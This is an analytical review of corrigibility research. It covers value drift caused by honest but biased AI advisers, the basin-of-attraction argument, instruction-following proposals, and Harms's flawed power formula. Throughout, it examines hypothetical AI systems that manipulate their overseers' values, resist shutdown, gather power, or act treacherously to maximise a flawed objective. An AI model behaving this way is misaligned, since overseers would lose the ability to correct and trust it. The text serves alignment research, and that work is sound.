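Wei Dai replied that many users have little idea how they want their values to change. The AI would then have to fill in the details according to its own tendencies, and the user might end up far from where normal reflection would have led. He also doubted that caution about values would work well if every other field was advancing very fast. He said he was asking only for an AI as competent at philosophy as at science and persuasion, not for one that made no moral errors.

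Dai then listed problems that he thought corrigibility leaves open: how to protect against value drift caused by AI, what an AI should do when its user doesn't know how she wants her values to change, and how to make AI competent at helping with moral questions. Christiano wrote, "I agree with all of this." He regards these problems as significantly less urgent than making AI corrigible, and worries more that AI will give people access to destructive technologies, or to other AI systems that existing alignment methods don't cover. His agreement is still a large concession, because the derivation from present wishes was supposed to explain why an AI would change its overseer only as she wants, and he accepts that it doesn't settle what the AI should do when she has no clear wish.

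Christiano did question whether AI deserves special concern here, asking Dai whether it would cause much worse value drift than other technology. Dai answered that once superintelligent AI exists, all or most contact between people will pass through it, which must affect them more than any earlier change in communications. Christiano agreed that the effect would be larger than that of past changes in technology, but not that it would exceed every change people might see before superintelligence arrives. He thought it plausible that new kinds of jobs, compulsory schooling, weaker family ties and declining religion have had a larger unendorsed effect on values over the last few centuries than AI will have. An aligned AI would at least be trying to keep such effects small, whereas nobody designed industrial employment to do so.

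Neither of them offered evidence about the size of these effects, and they probably could not have in 2018. Christiano's comparison is a fair reply to the assumption that human values would stay the same without AI's influence. But it sets a lower standard than he began with. If schooling and factory work changed people in ways they never endorsed, an AI could do less damage than either and still leave people worse off than normal reflection would.

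A corrigible AI also depends on its overseer to discover what is wrong with it and rebuild it to match her values, whereas a school doesn't depend on its pupils in this way. This difference matters for the basin argument in particular because a change in the overseer's judgment also changes the corrections the AI receives. Even a modest influence from the AI could therefore matter more than a larger one from another source.

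### When present wishes conflict

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, has suggested that a corrigible agent wants what its overseer wants at all times. If the overseer doesn't want the agent to manipulate her future values, he reasoned, then the agent doesn't want to either. This argument assumes that the overseer's present wishes count against manipulation. In reply, Max Harms, who proposes training AI to have corrigibility as its only goal, described a case in which those wishes count both for and against it.

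Harms gives an example in which Max, on Monday, would like to be more drawn to exercise on Tuesday, but is wary of self-modification and doesn't trust the AI to rearrange his neurons. Harms thinks a corrigible AI should set Max's preferences aside and follow Max's instructions, even if his mistrust is unjustified. An AI built to do what Max wants might instead change what he will want on Tuesday, because that is what he fundamentally wants on Monday.

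Herd replied that he both wants and doesn't want such help. Since this confuses him, it ought to confuse his AI, which should ask when and how he would like it to influence him. He granted that things could go wrong if the AI guessed instead of asking. Harms answered that Max's confusion needn't confuse the AI. An AI confident that it understood Max better than he understood himself would have no reason to ask, and might not even shut down when he told it to.

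An act-based agent handles this example better than Harms's reply suggests. It predicts how Max would rate the act of rearranging his neurons tonight, not whether he would like the result, and Monday's Max, who mistrusts the procedure, would rate it low. But in Christiano's scheme the rating comes from an imagined Max who has had a few hours to think. If his mistrust is unjustified, those hours may remove it. The agent would then predict approval and act while the real Max still objected. Harms's example is therefore a serious problem for agents that act on idealized preferences, but a much smaller one for agents that wait for the overseer to say yes.

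In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), Herd proposes that an AI's central goal should be to follow its overseer's instructions as she meant them, and to check with her when the meaning is uncertain. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human breadth of ability.) He compares such an AI to a good employee, who may be quite sure that the boss deep down wants a vacation but won't arrange a month's cover without asking, because the boss would probably dislike having someone else make that decision.

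Herd also claims a basin of attraction for this design, but he attributes it mainly to collaboration, in which the human asks questions, notices when the AI is going off course, and adjusts it. He expects this to work if AI improves over months or years, so that people have time to ask it the right questions before it is capable enough to manipulate them. He concedes that an AI which took instruction-following to an extreme "might manipulate you into its preferred scenarios", even if its overseer had ordered it not to pursue them directly.

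A commenter on Herd's post pointed out that people often want to hear agreeable things, which is a problem for any AI guided by their present wishes. If someone asks an AI which politician to elect, no quick check will show whether the answer is true or merely welcome. The commenter doubted that instructing the AI to tell the truth would help someone who wasn't deeply motivated to hear it, and thought the AI would probably believe its own flattery. A person without that motivation might object to covert influence in general and still reward each instance of it.

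By *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd had become less confident that the approach would be easy. An AI trained to carry out its latest instruction has a reason to resist anyone who would replace that instruction. He proposes a standing instruction to put future commands above the current task, perhaps with "careful instructions to prevent the AGI from coercing its Principal". He says the resulting ranked list feels uncomfortably like a clumsy hack. The proposal also brings back the separate clause that Christiano hoped to do without, although here the overseer can write it in ordinary language and revise it later.

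Peter McCluskey argues in *Corrigibility scales to value alignment* (2026) that corrigibility is enough to align an AI permanently with its overseer. As the AI learns what she wants, she will need to give it fewer instructions, until it is practically indistinguishable from an AI that shares her values. If her instructions differ from what she values, a capable AI should be able to enlighten her. McCluskey adopts Harms's definition of corrigibility, which includes a preference against manipulation, so he assumes this protection, whereas Christiano tries to derive it.

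A commenter objected that Harms's kind of AI does what its overseer means rather than what she wants. It warns her if it expects her to regret a decision, but goes ahead if she insists. McCluskey expects what she means and what she wants to converge as people receive superhuman help and give broader instructions. The commenter thought that the AI would become less safe to the extent that they converged, and the exercise example suggests why. When instructions are broader, the AI has to guess more about which changes in herself the overseer would welcome.

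McCluskey compares the overseer's trust in the AI to a driver's trust in an honest mechanic, whose advice about wheel alignment the driver can take without following the reasoning. He expects the overseer's trust to grow as she sees more evidence that the AI is helpful. He sees some risk that she will get used to endorsing whatever it proposes. He is unsure how to analyze this risk, but it seems to him easier to avoid than the biggest ones. It may be one of the biggest for the derivation from present wishes, because an AI could predict such an overseer perfectly and still expect her not to object to anything it did.

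## The objection that AI influence can carry the overseer off course

Wei Dai's main example against the basin argument, from the comments on Armstrong's 2018 post, is an AI that does almost everything right and still leads its user to a wrong conclusion. His objection doesn't depend on the overseer becoming complacent or on the AI wanting to deceive her.

### An honest adviser with a bias

The AI in Dai's example is an honest adviser with a slightly biased understanding of moral philosophy. It starts by telling the user that it wants to discuss X because, as far as it can tell, he probably should value X, and the question will matter soon.

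The AI is sincere in all of this, but it gives some types of moral argument too much weight and others too little. It also works hard to make the arguments easy to understand, which unintentionally makes them very convincing. Dai thought the same could happen with a factual belief or a choice of strategy.

Christiano's questioning test can't expose this adviser's bias, because the adviser isn't lying. The user could ask which arguments it finds weak and how their supporters would defend them. But the bias also affects which defenses the AI takes seriously, so its honest answer will probably be slanted the same way. To detect the bias, the user needs a standard that doesn't come from the AI or a copy of it, such as his own training in philosophy or an adviser with different habits of thought.

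The adviser counts as corrigible by Christiano's test, and Dai doesn't dispute the verdict. He is arguing that a corrigible AI can do this.

In a 2022 discussion, a commenter who called the basin argument brilliant thought it could fail only if the AI systems nudged people toward different preferences, which would take "a lot of backbending on the AI's part". Dai's adviser does this simply by teaching what it believes. The same commenter found it hard to imagine every AI in a long line of successors looking back at its creators and making the same mistake. But once the adviser has persuaded its user, the user holds the mistaken belief himself, so even a successor that understood him perfectly would conclude that he values X.

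Dai returned to the problem in 2019, in a comment on *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*, a post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub). The post considers how an overseer could verify that an AI respects people's short-term preferences, as Christiano's act-based agents are supposed to do. Dai asked what "short-term preferences" meant. He guessed from Christiano's earlier writing that they included things like gaining resources and staying in control, and he pointed out that people can misunderstand both. If an argument from his AI changed his mind, he wrote, he might lose control without realizing it. An AI that protected his control as he understood it would then have no reason to intervene.

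Dai also argued that an AI limited to its owner's understanding of which short-term preferences serve long-term goals might fall behind other people's AI systems if those used a superhuman understanding. That would give the owner a reason to let the AI decide what counts as being in control. Hubinger, answering a related comment, said he thought there was something real in the idea of act-based corrigibility, but that nobody yet had a definition he would be happy with.

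### Errors about how people want to change

Christiano hopes that an AI will influence its user's values in the way the user wants, but to do this the AI has to know the user's meta-preferences. Dai saw two ways this could go wrong.

One is that small errors in the AI's understanding of those meta-preferences "could snowball into large amounts of value drift". He saw no obvious basin of attraction that would protect against this, even if the AI was corrigible. He didn't describe a mechanism, but Christiano's choice to have the AI follow the current user suggests one. Suppose an AI slightly overestimates how much its user likes to have her opinions challenged. Their conversations make her a little more receptive to unfamiliar arguments than she would have chosen to be. When the AI next asks how much challenge she wants, she sincerely asks for more, and the AI overshoots again.

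Some invented numbers illustrate how much this feedback matters. If each of 100 conversations moves the overseer one unit in a random direction, most of the movements cancel, and she typically ends up about 10 units from where she began. If they all move her in the same direction, she ends up 100 units away. A single error of one unit that grows by 5 percent with each conversation reaches about 130 units after 100 conversations. If her corrections instead shrink it by 5 percent each time, less than a hundredth of a unit remains.

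According to the basin argument, errors will shrink because the overseer notices them and the AI wants her to. This is plausible for errors about her taste in music. An error about how she wants to change is harder for her to notice, because she has to judge the change after it has already affected her thinking. She could partly get around this by keeping a record of her earlier views or listening to friends who don't use the AI. Neither Dai nor Christiano had measurements showing whether such errors grow or shrink in practice.

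Dai's other worry is that an AI's own tendencies would decide the outcome for users with only vague wishes. This worry applies even if the AI makes no errors about those wishes. In one of Armstrong's examples, a billionaire with vague ideas about charity asks his valet to teach him what makes a charity good. The valet could steer him toward effective altruism, get him to focus on administrative costs, appeal to his emotions, or emphasize or downplay his own community. Armstrong thinks all of these fit broadly within the billionaire's underdeveloped values and meta-values.

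An AI in the valet's place could predict the billionaire's wishes perfectly and find that every option was consistent with them. Two AI systems with different habits might lead him to different charities, and he would approve of either. As Rohin Shah suggested, the AI could describe the options and let the billionaire choose. This would help, but the AI would still have to decide which options to mention and how to describe them.

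### Christiano's replies

Christiano's reply to the honest adviser was that nobody can eliminate moral error, but an AI can be cautious about irreversible commitments. This caution protects well against a single dramatic mistake, such as a permanent change to someone's brain, but less well against drift, because an ordinary conversation about ethics doesn't look like an irreversible commitment. The person can always change her mind back, but after enough conversations she may no longer want to, and the AI might never have reached a point where its caution made it stop.

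Christiano agreed that corrigibility leaves Dai's problems open, though he thought them less urgent. He connected one of them, the AI's competence in moral questions, to a more general problem he considered especially important, which is that AI may have its greatest advantage over humans in tasks with rapid feedback. A system designed to persuade people can get feedback within minutes on whether a message worked. Feedback on whether a moral conclusion was correct doesn't come that quickly, so AI might become much better at persuading people than at judging moral questions. Christiano thought amplification might help, as might debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge.

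He also qualified his comparison between AI and earlier social changes such as compulsory schooling. He saw no principled reason to expect the earlier changes in values to be good and the changes from AI to be bad, and guessed that both would be positive on average if people gave up nothing by letting them happen. But people today can still let their values develop in whatever way they most endorse, and they lose that option if they let their values drift with anything less than full reflection. On this view, even mild, well-meant influence from AI could mean a large loss, which is close to Dai's point.

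Christiano expected that he and Dai would still disagree about what to do, because they disagreed about the size of the problems.

### A second basin

Dai's April 2022 post, *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, uses the basin argument's first premise against its conclusion. That premise is Christiano's warning that an agent with distorted preferences would pass the distortion on to its successors, perhaps in a worse form. If the overseer and her corrigible AI together form an agent with a distorted version of her true values, they would pass on the distortion too, unless there is a second basin around her true values.

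Dai sorted the distortions into wrong values, wrong meta-preferences, and ignorance in dangerous new situations. People with wrong meta-preferences may be uninterested in arguments against their moral beliefs, coerce those who disagree, or award status for moral certainty. People in a new situation may not know which people and AI systems to surround themselves with, or how to treat messages that an AI may have optimized to persuade them.

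A second basin would also help an AI that learns human values directly, so Dai thought that he and others who had accepted Christiano's argument should perhaps "pay a bit more attention to other approaches".

His conclusion depends on corrigibility and value learning starting at similar distances from the center of the basin, which may not be true. An overseer's distortions are human, but an AI that has learned its values from data might have errors that no human ever had, and a basin wide enough for a bigot might not be wide enough for that AI. One commenter made a related point when he doubted that Dai's question mattered much for technical research. He wrote that designers should aim for AI values at least within the human range whether or not there is a broad basin, and that a broad basin would give them more room for error.

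Some people think that value learning has its own basin. *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* says researchers have understood this for around a decade, and argues that the basin should extend to quite crude approximations of alignment, because misalignment in a constructed agent is a design flaw and ought to be corrected like a flaw in any other constructed object. This may explain why an AI would move toward its makers' values, but not why its makers would move toward better values, as Dai's second basin requires.

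### Whether people would be careful enough

Abram Demski guessed in reply that there is a broad basin around human values "if we're appropriately careful in some sense", and that the same is true of corrigibility. He pictured a basin very thick along some dimensions and very thin along others, so a design could recover from a large error in one respect but not from a small error in another.

For Demski, being careful might mean building a system that tries to work out values roughly as humans do. The system would look for mistakes in its reasoning, using its current best guess about what counts as a mistake. If it started close enough to the human position, it could remove mistakes faster than it added them. He thought that broad principles of learning and thinking are harder to get wrong than specific questions of value, and that good principles tend to correct themselves, partly because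 people can observe which ones are useful in practice. Each system in the series would aim at the same abstract target, what human values should be if people did more philosophy, whereas systems that each built on the current best guess would be taking a random walk.

A system that aimed at what its user would value after more philosophy, as Demski proposes, would have a reason to undo the honest adviser's work. A system with Christiano's target would not, because it would follow the current user. Demski's proposal could therefore prevent snowballing, but only if the system had a sound enough idea of good philosophy, which the adviser lacked.

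Dai asked how likely humanity was to be that careful. He estimated that at most three people were working full time on how to do philosophy well, or on meta-preferences, in relation to AI risk, or about 0.0000001 percent of humanity's resources. Around 2012, some people had told him to expect much more effort as advanced AI came closer. Dai thought this was happening for some technical problems but not for these. He thought that unless this changed soon, people would have to hope that the basin happened to be thick along every dimension.

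Other commenters expected the distortions to correct themselves. One described Dai's examples as cases of "being stupid", which agents generally have an incentive to do something about unless they are too stupid to think of it. Another felt that people could find what was wrong in each example by checking it against reality. This commenter also reported that Nate Soares, the lead author of the 2015 paper on corrigibility, believed that different ways of deliberating about morality lead to the same conclusions, but hadn't had a chance to ask him why.

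These replies are most convincing when the problem is ignorance, because someone who tries an unsafe modification to her mind may suffer for it, and others can learn from her. The replies are least convincing when the problem is bad meta-preferences. A community that rewards moral certainty and avoids opposing arguments may never get the feedback that would correct those preferences.

### Whether corrigibility avoids lock-in

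The commenter davidad defended corrigibility as a direct protection against lock-in, the danger that mistakes become permanent. He thought most people in the discussion would regard the distortions Dai described as unfortunate but acceptable in a transition to superintelligence, because something recognizably human would survive. He counted them as existential catastrophes only if they lasted for a substantial part of the future. Dai replied that a corrigible AI could help an overseer lock in her mistakes, whereas people could at least inspect the meta-preferences of an AI that had learned her values.

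The overseer's own faults could disable both corrigibility and Dai's inspection as safeguards. Corrigibility lets an overseer change course, but a ruler who is sure that his creed is correct won't do so, and may order the AI to make the creed permanent. A corrigible AI in Christiano's sense would presumably warn him first. Dai's inspection requires tools that can read an AI's meta-preferences and people who would recognize a bad one. An overseer who likes advisers to agree with her might think the same preference reasonable in her AI. An advantage of inspection is that outsiders could take part, if the overseer let them.

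Davidad's distinction also fits some distortions better than others. A wrong belief about animals or foreigners does limited damage if people later abandon it, but a habit of ignoring criticism tends to perpetuate itself and can become permanent without anyone intending it.

### When every step has approval

A commenter on Dai's post granted that some basin exists, but asked whether it has one resting place or several. He first considered an absurd case in which an AI installs a control system in every human so that they all ask for paperclips, and then obediently makes paperclips. He set it aside because almost anyone asked beforehand would have refused, and an AI could easily predict that. He was more worried about a series of steps that each seem reasonable and cautious to the people living at the time.

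Those people would have grown up in a society that the AI had helped to build, and fashions would also change their opinions. Even if the AI never deceived anyone, the commenter thought it would be astonishing if such a system could follow only one course over many generations. He also noted that any stable state the society reached must look good to the people living in it, since otherwise they would ask the AI to change it. Their approval therefore can't show whether that state is good or terrible.

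He looked for tests that don't rely on approval. If future people are far more intelligent than us, we may object to their choices only because we don't understand them. To settle such a disagreement, he suggested imagining people slightly more capable than either side, giving them both sides' memories, and asking them who is right. But he thinks we would be right to object if future people all had electrodes stimulating the pleasure centers of their brains. For this case, he proposed asking whether a change has destroyed people's ability to survive as hunter-gatherers and rebuild a civilization, but only as an occasional tie-breaker.

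Both tests are of limited use. Someone would have to create or simulate the more capable judges without adding a bias, which is the same problem that arises with the honest adviser. The survival test would rule out the electrodes, but a society with repugnant morals might still pass it by being very good at hunting and gathering.

*What's your P(weird)*, a later forum post, extends the worry to technologies that act on desires directly, including drug design, genetic engineering and changes to the brain. Its author compares an AI that follows human values under these conditions to a self-driving car that steers by a weather vane attached to its own front. Most people might endorse each change on reflection, and the result could still be a society whose values barely overlap with ours. The author's hunch is that something like this has a roughly 50 percent chance of happening.

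A critic answered that a superintelligent AI would foresee this and wouldn't let the future become a "random hodgepodge". At the very least, the critic argued, it could cure diseases, improve the world by present standards, prevent anyone from building another superintelligence, and turn itself off. An AI with fixed values of its own could reasonably do this, but an AI that is corrigible to its current users could only warn them. If they had thought about the next step and still wanted it, the AI could stop them only by overruling them on behalf of people who had lived earlier, and it would then no longer be corrigible in the sense Christiano chose.

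The critic also argued that people confuse changes in their ultimate ends with changes in what they want as a means to those ends. Learning more about the world can rightly change the means, the critic said, but a change in the ends is almost certainly bad, so a well-aligned AI should lock the ends in at once. The author wasn't sure that people could say which of their wishes are ultimate ends. If they can't, an AI would have to decide for them, with the same freedom that Armstrong's valet had.

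### Dai's view in 2025

Dai still held these concerns in November 2025, when he published *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a list of problems in AI risk that he had tried to make clearer to himself and others. He includes corrigibility among the alignment ideas that he thinks have problems. He lists "intentional and unintentional manipulation" of humans by AI separately, as one of the things that can go wrong when people face very unfamiliar situations. A third entry is the need for AI to be competent at philosophy. He and Christiano had agreed on much the same division in 2018, but Dai gives no sign of thinking that the other problems can wait.

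In the comments on *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, Dai recalled that Christiano had acknowledged some of his criticisms of amplification and attempted solutions that Dai was "not convinced really work". Dai preferred to pause or stop AI development, with improving AIs' philosophical competence as part of the fallback. He worried that it would be much easier to make an AI look philosophically competent than to make it competent. An AI that only looked competent would be a more dangerous version of his honest adviser, because users would have better reasons to trust it.

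One reader proposed ranking the problems on Dai's list by how plausible a story anyone could tell of each causing a catastrophe even with an AI that was corrigible and aligned in the ordinary sense. The reader argued that the longer a problem had gone without such a story, the more likely it was that leaving it unsolved would do no great harm. Dai's earlier post *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* offers another explanation, which is that a problem can be neglected because many people, including those who make the key decisions, share a blind spot. That is possible, but it doesn't explain how the problem would lead to catastrophe. The honest adviser example shows how one person could come to value one wrong thing. To cause a catastrophe, the errors would have to grow over time or push a great many people in the same direction.

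## Proposals to build non-manipulation into the AI's goal

Dai's honest adviser changes what its user values while sincerely trying to help him. Some researchers would limit this kind of influence directly by making non-manipulation part of the AI's goal. They need a description of manipulation that a machine can apply and that doesn't also stop the AI from teaching, warning or protecting its overseer.

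### The 2015 requirement and its later history

Soares and colleagues (2015) require that the AI not manipulate its programmers or deceive them about anything, but their mathematics deals only with influence over the shutdown button.

Later formal work has tended to keep the shutdown button but drop the general requirement that the AI not manipulate its overseers. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists that requirement among the original demands but sets it aside as beyond the paper's scope. One of the paper's own requirements is that an agent not try to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances. The agent may still cause such requests, since it might do well to encourage people to shut it down if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. That would be deliberate influence on its overseer, so a ban on all influence would be too strict even for the narrow shutdown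 problem.

MIRI researchers later wrote that they partly regretted describing the problem as a choice between normal operation and shutdown. They had wanted to know how an AI could learn its preferences from people without removing the machinery that lets them adjust it or manipulating them into expressing preferences that are easy to satisfy. They had also wanted to know how to avoid an AI that predicts where all the adjustments would end up, adopts that result at once, and ignores people when they protest that they made a mistake.

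Max Harms, who works at MIRI, thinks the 2015 approach failed partly because it tried to assemble corrigibility from separate pieces. He compares this to trying to build an animal by growing its organs separately and stitching them together, which fails because the organs die, never having been part of a living whole.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

Harms's alternative, published in 2024, is Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST). The AI's only goal is to empower its overseer to understand, guide and correct it. It has no task of its own that correction could interrupt, and it follows instructions because doing so is part of keeping the overseer in control.

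Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, say that such an AI should accept shutdown or a change of goal "without resistance, deception, or manipulation". They also suggest that corrigibility may reinforce itself, because an AI that wants to empower its overseer has a reason to get better at it. This is Harms's version of the basin argument. Their plan for testing it includes checking whether an AI gradually disempowers or manipulates its overseer, and whether its corrigibility weakens over long use.

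Potham and Harms would teach a language model the idea partly through short labelled stories. In one, the overseer orders a pamphlet claiming that the Holocaust was invented, and the AI refuses and offers accurate history to educate him. They label this a failure, because the AI is pursuing something other than the overseer's power to correct it. By this standard, teaching people the truth when they haven't asked for it can count as a departure from corrigibility. The drawback is that a perfectly corrigible AI would write the pamphlet. Potham and Harms recommend technical limits on certain harmful actions whatever the overseer commands, but if corrigibility is to remain the AI's only goal, those limits would have to come from outside that goal.

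In an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Harms called his own strategy extremely dangerous and said it would be much wiser to slow down AI development. He also said that essentially no empirical work had followed from his proposal.

### Measuring the overseer's power

Harms tried to express the goal mathematically, starting with a measure of how much power a person has. People have power, in his sense, when their values affect the world through what they choose to do. His formula is

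power(x) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

where

- x is the situation, including anything the AI has arranged in it;
- v and v′ are two sets of values the overseer might have, drawn separately from a fixed distribution Q, and each assigns a score to every outcome;
- a is the action she would take if she had values v, and a′ the action she would take if she had values v′;
- d is the outcome if she takes action a but really has values v′, and d′ is the outcome if she takes action a′ and really has values v′;
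- E is the average over all of these draws.

The formula measures how much better things go, by the standards of v, when the overseer acts on v than when she acts on v′. In the first term, she acts as if she held values she doesn't hold. *Harms* includes this mismatch so that the AI will respond to her actions and gain nothing by reading her values from her face and bypassing her.

His example is Queen Alice, who scores pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favorite food 90 percent of the time and each of the others 5 percent of the time. Her clumsy servants bring what she ordered 70 percent of the time and each of the other foods 15 percent of the time. Her expected score is 44.5 points per meal. If she ordered according to random values, it would be the average of the three scores, about 13.3. Her power is the difference, about 31. This is her power given her particular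 values, and the full formula averages over all the values in Q. If the servants always brought what she ordered, her power would rise to about 57. If they ignored her orders and always brought the food that her body language revealed as her favorite, her power would be zero, even though she would get pizza at every meal.

A commenter asked why an AI with this goal wouldn't manipulate what Alice orders while leaving her values alone. For example, pizza might be the easiest food to provide, so the AI could get her to order it every time. Harms replied that Alice's power would then be zero under the formula. If she says "Pizza, please!" whatever her values are, then a and a′ are the same action, d and d′ have the same probability of being any given meal, and the two terms cancel. The AI therefore has a reason to avoid forcing her order.

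The same reasoning covers some kinds of deception. If the AI misleads Alice about what is in the dishes, her orders will serve her values less well, and her measured power will fall. But if the AI persuades her to love pizza, her orders for it will still express her values, so her measured power won't fall.

This follows from holding Q fixed. Harms first considered using the probabilities of the values Alice might actually have, but an AI could then raise her measured power by changing those probabilities, for example by making her values more random. He therefore specifies Q in advance and gives simpler values more weight, in effect replacing the overseer's changeable values with a constant. An AI that maximizes her power gains nothing merely by changing her values, but it also has no reason to preserve them. Harms acknowledges that such an AI would entirely reshape her values if doing so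 gave her more power.

### A penalty for changing her values

For this reason he adds a second factor, in which her actual values do appear:

corrigibility = empowerment × similarity

Empowerment is how much the AI's behavior raises the overseer's expected power, compared with an AI that does nothing. Similarity compares the probability distribution over her values given the AI's behavior with the distribution if the AI did nothing. It equals 1 if the two distributions are identical and approaches 0 as they diverge.

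Because the formula multiplies the two factors, it penalizes changing the overseer's values but doesn't forbid it. In a hypothetical example, an AI could give her 10 units of power and leave her values unchanged, or give her 20 units through a training course that also changed her values, reducing the similarity to 0.6. The first option would score 10 and the second 12, so the AI would choose the course.

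The penalty is also too strict in other cases. Harms notes that it discourages the AI from discussing the history of philosophy with the overseer, since she might learn something that changes her values. It might even give the AI a reason to brainwash her to undo changes that its own earlier actions caused. A commenter adds that the AI couldn't defend her against manipulation by other people, perhaps even if she asked, because her values have to stay close to what they would have been without its help. Harms agrees and thinks the problem is worse, since in the extreme the AI might manipulate her on behalf of the outsiders who would have influenced her if it had done nothing.

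The comparison becomes stranger over longer periods. If the AI did nothing, its overseer would presumably switch it off and build another. If the replacement would have changed her values, the actual AI has a reason to change them in the same way.

### The AI that freezes for a minute

Harms's remedy is to make the comparison local in time. He imagines an AI with a one in 10³⁰ chance of taking no action during any given minute. The baseline is what the overseer would value if the AI froze for this minute, which is roughly what she values now. An AI with this baseline could build her a fortress against propagandists when she asked for one. Her values might end up very different from those she would have had if the AI had never acted, but only slightly different from those she would have if it froze for a minute.

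With this baseline, Harms, like Christiano, chooses the current overseer over the original one, which raises the same question about drift. Each minute's comparison starts from the overseer as she is at that minute, including all earlier changes. Many small shifts can therefore add up to a large one that no single comparison detects.

One of the similarity measures Harms suggests barely penalizes gradual influence. The measure is e raised to the power −D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose the AI's estimate of the overseer's position on some moral question is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each minute of conversation moves the curve by 0.001 in the same direction. For two bell curves of equal width, D is half the square of the distance between them, so the similarity for a single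 minute is 0.9999995. After 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours, the curve has moved by 10, and its similarity to the original is about 2 × 10⁻²². Even if the AI had to multiply together the similarities for all 10,000 minutes, the result would be 0.995, because dividing a change into n equal steps divides the total of the D values by n.

The AI would not necessarily take advantage of this, since changing the overseer's values does not directly increase its power score. The calculation matters most for influence that nobody intends, such as that of Dai's adviser, and for ways of empowering the overseer that happen to change her values.

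Harms also considers a wider window, in which the AI serves the present overseer but is also penalized, less heavily, for manipulating her past and future selves. Widening the window would catch more drift, but it would also bring back more of the difficulties with teaching and defense.

Another commenter proposed that each instruction should allow the AI a certain amount of influence. An AI asked to teach philosophy would use an ordinary amount, without steering the student toward a conclusion or trying to keep her from changing her mind. Harms liked the idea, but worried that an AI might misuse the influence it was allowed. A propagandist might offer resources to any AI that brainwashed its overseer, and the AI could use the influence allowed for a philosophy lesson to accept the offer. Someone would also have to decide how much influence is ordinary for an AI that is more persuasive than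 any human teacher has ever been.

Harms never wanted developers to train an AI on his formula, and expected carefully chosen examples to work better. A commenter asked how he would choose them when people disagree about what manipulation is. He suggested beginning with uncontroversial cases in a narrow set of familiar tasks, training the AI to be passive everywhere else, and gradually relaxing that restriction. This avoids needing a definition at the start, but disputed cases, such as moral teaching, would come up as soon as developers began relaxing it.

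### How the formula rewards ruin

In 2025 Harms reported that his measure of power has a much worse flaw: an AI maximizing it would have a reason to ruin the universe. This is because the measure subtracts one term from another, so an AI can increase it by raising the first term or lowering the second, and the AI can tell which term's scenario it is in.

In the first term, the overseer acts on v but has values v′, so her action and her values usually disagree. In the second, she acts on v′ and has values v′, so they agree. An AI that knows her well can therefore obey her when her action doesn't match her values and make the world as terrible as possible when it does. When v and v′ are the same, both terms are equally bad and cancel, so the AI loses nothing. People's actions generally do match their values in real life, so the AI would be destructive there and obedient only in the imaginary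 cases.

To see the size of the incentive, suppose people love either cake or pizza, with equal probability, and score their favorite food at 1, the other at 0, and a ruined world at −10. An obedient AI serves whatever the person orders. A treacherous one ruins the world if the order matches the person's real taste, and otherwise serves the order. A spiteful one serves the order but destroys everything that people with the other taste care about, so those people would score the result at −10.

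| Measure of power | Obedient AI | Treacherous AI | Spiteful AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Without the second term | 1 | −4.5 | 1 |
| With a third set of values | 0.5 | 0.25 | 5.5 |

The lower two rows are patches that Harms considered. The simpler one drops the second term and maximizes E[v(d)] alone. Treachery then scores badly, but Harms worries about what the AI would do when the overseer's action didn't clearly reveal her values. It might favor what someone with simple or typical values would want, and since most values are easier to satisfy with more power, it might gather power for itself until she made her values clear.

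His other patch keeps the subtraction and draws a third set of values, v\*, as the overseer's real values in the second term. Her action and her real values are then unrelated in both terms, so the AI can no longer tell the terms apart. Harms objects that this makes the formula more complicated, keeps the minus sign, and doesn't clearly capture what he means by power. The spiteful AI shows one danger of keeping the minus sign. Harms had noticed in 2024 that an AI could raise his measure by making the world that suits one set of values worse according to the others, and was unsure how much to worry about it. The second patch leaves this incentive intact in the cake and pizza example.

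Harms abandoned the formula and keeps it only as a cautionary tale. He still favors corrigibility as a single target, though he has come to doubt how far developers could improve such an AI by trial and error. The error was in the power factor, so a penalty for manipulation might still work. But Harms already considered the similarity factor inadequate, so neither factor is ready to use. He found the problem in the power factor about a year after publishing the formula, and none of the researchers who read his work seems to have noticed it earlier. This is a reason for caution about other formulas that few people have checked.

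### Nayebi's ranked objectives

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, takes the opposite approach to Harms and gives the AI five separate objectives. In order of priority, they are:

1. Deference: propose an action and wait for the human's approval.
2. Access to the off-switch: leave the switch working as well as it would if the AI did nothing.
3. Truthfulness: make only true statements.
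4. Low impact: leave a range of other measured quantities as they would be if the AI did nothing.
5. Task reward: be useful.

The AI's total is a weighted sum of the five scores, with weights far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure in deference, truthfulness or low impact. Nayebi proves that in a single round, an AI that maximizes this total will wait for approval, leave the switch alone, tell the truth and minimize its impact. If the AI has learned the objectives imperfectly, the probability of a failure grows at most in proportion to the error.

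Nayebi's version of the 2015 requirements has no clause against manipulation in general. Its truthfulness requirement covers only lies about the state of the world and the AI's own observations. He argues that the low-impact objective blocks statements that are true but steer people toward irreversible outcomes. Whether it does depends on which quantities the designers measure. If none of them concerns the overseer's values or judgment, Dai's honest adviser would get a perfect score. If one does, the AI faces Harms's problem, because teaching the overseer anything important would count as impact.

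Nayebi suggests measuring, among other things, the chance that somebody presses the off-switch, and penalizing the AI for any change it causes in that chance, up or down. This discourages the AI from talking people into or out of a shutdown. But an AI that reported a fault in itself would also make a press more likely, so it could avoid the penalty by staying silent. The truthfulness objective permits that silence, whereas Christiano's broad corrigibility requires the AI to report the fault.

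The baseline changed between versions of the paper. Nayebi (2025) assumed that the world would stay exactly as it was if the AI did nothing, so the AI could have been penalized when its overseer changed her mind for reasons of her own. The 2026 version assumes that people and their surroundings would develop naturally for one step. This baseline is close to Harms's frozen minute, and it allows small effects to accumulate in the same way.

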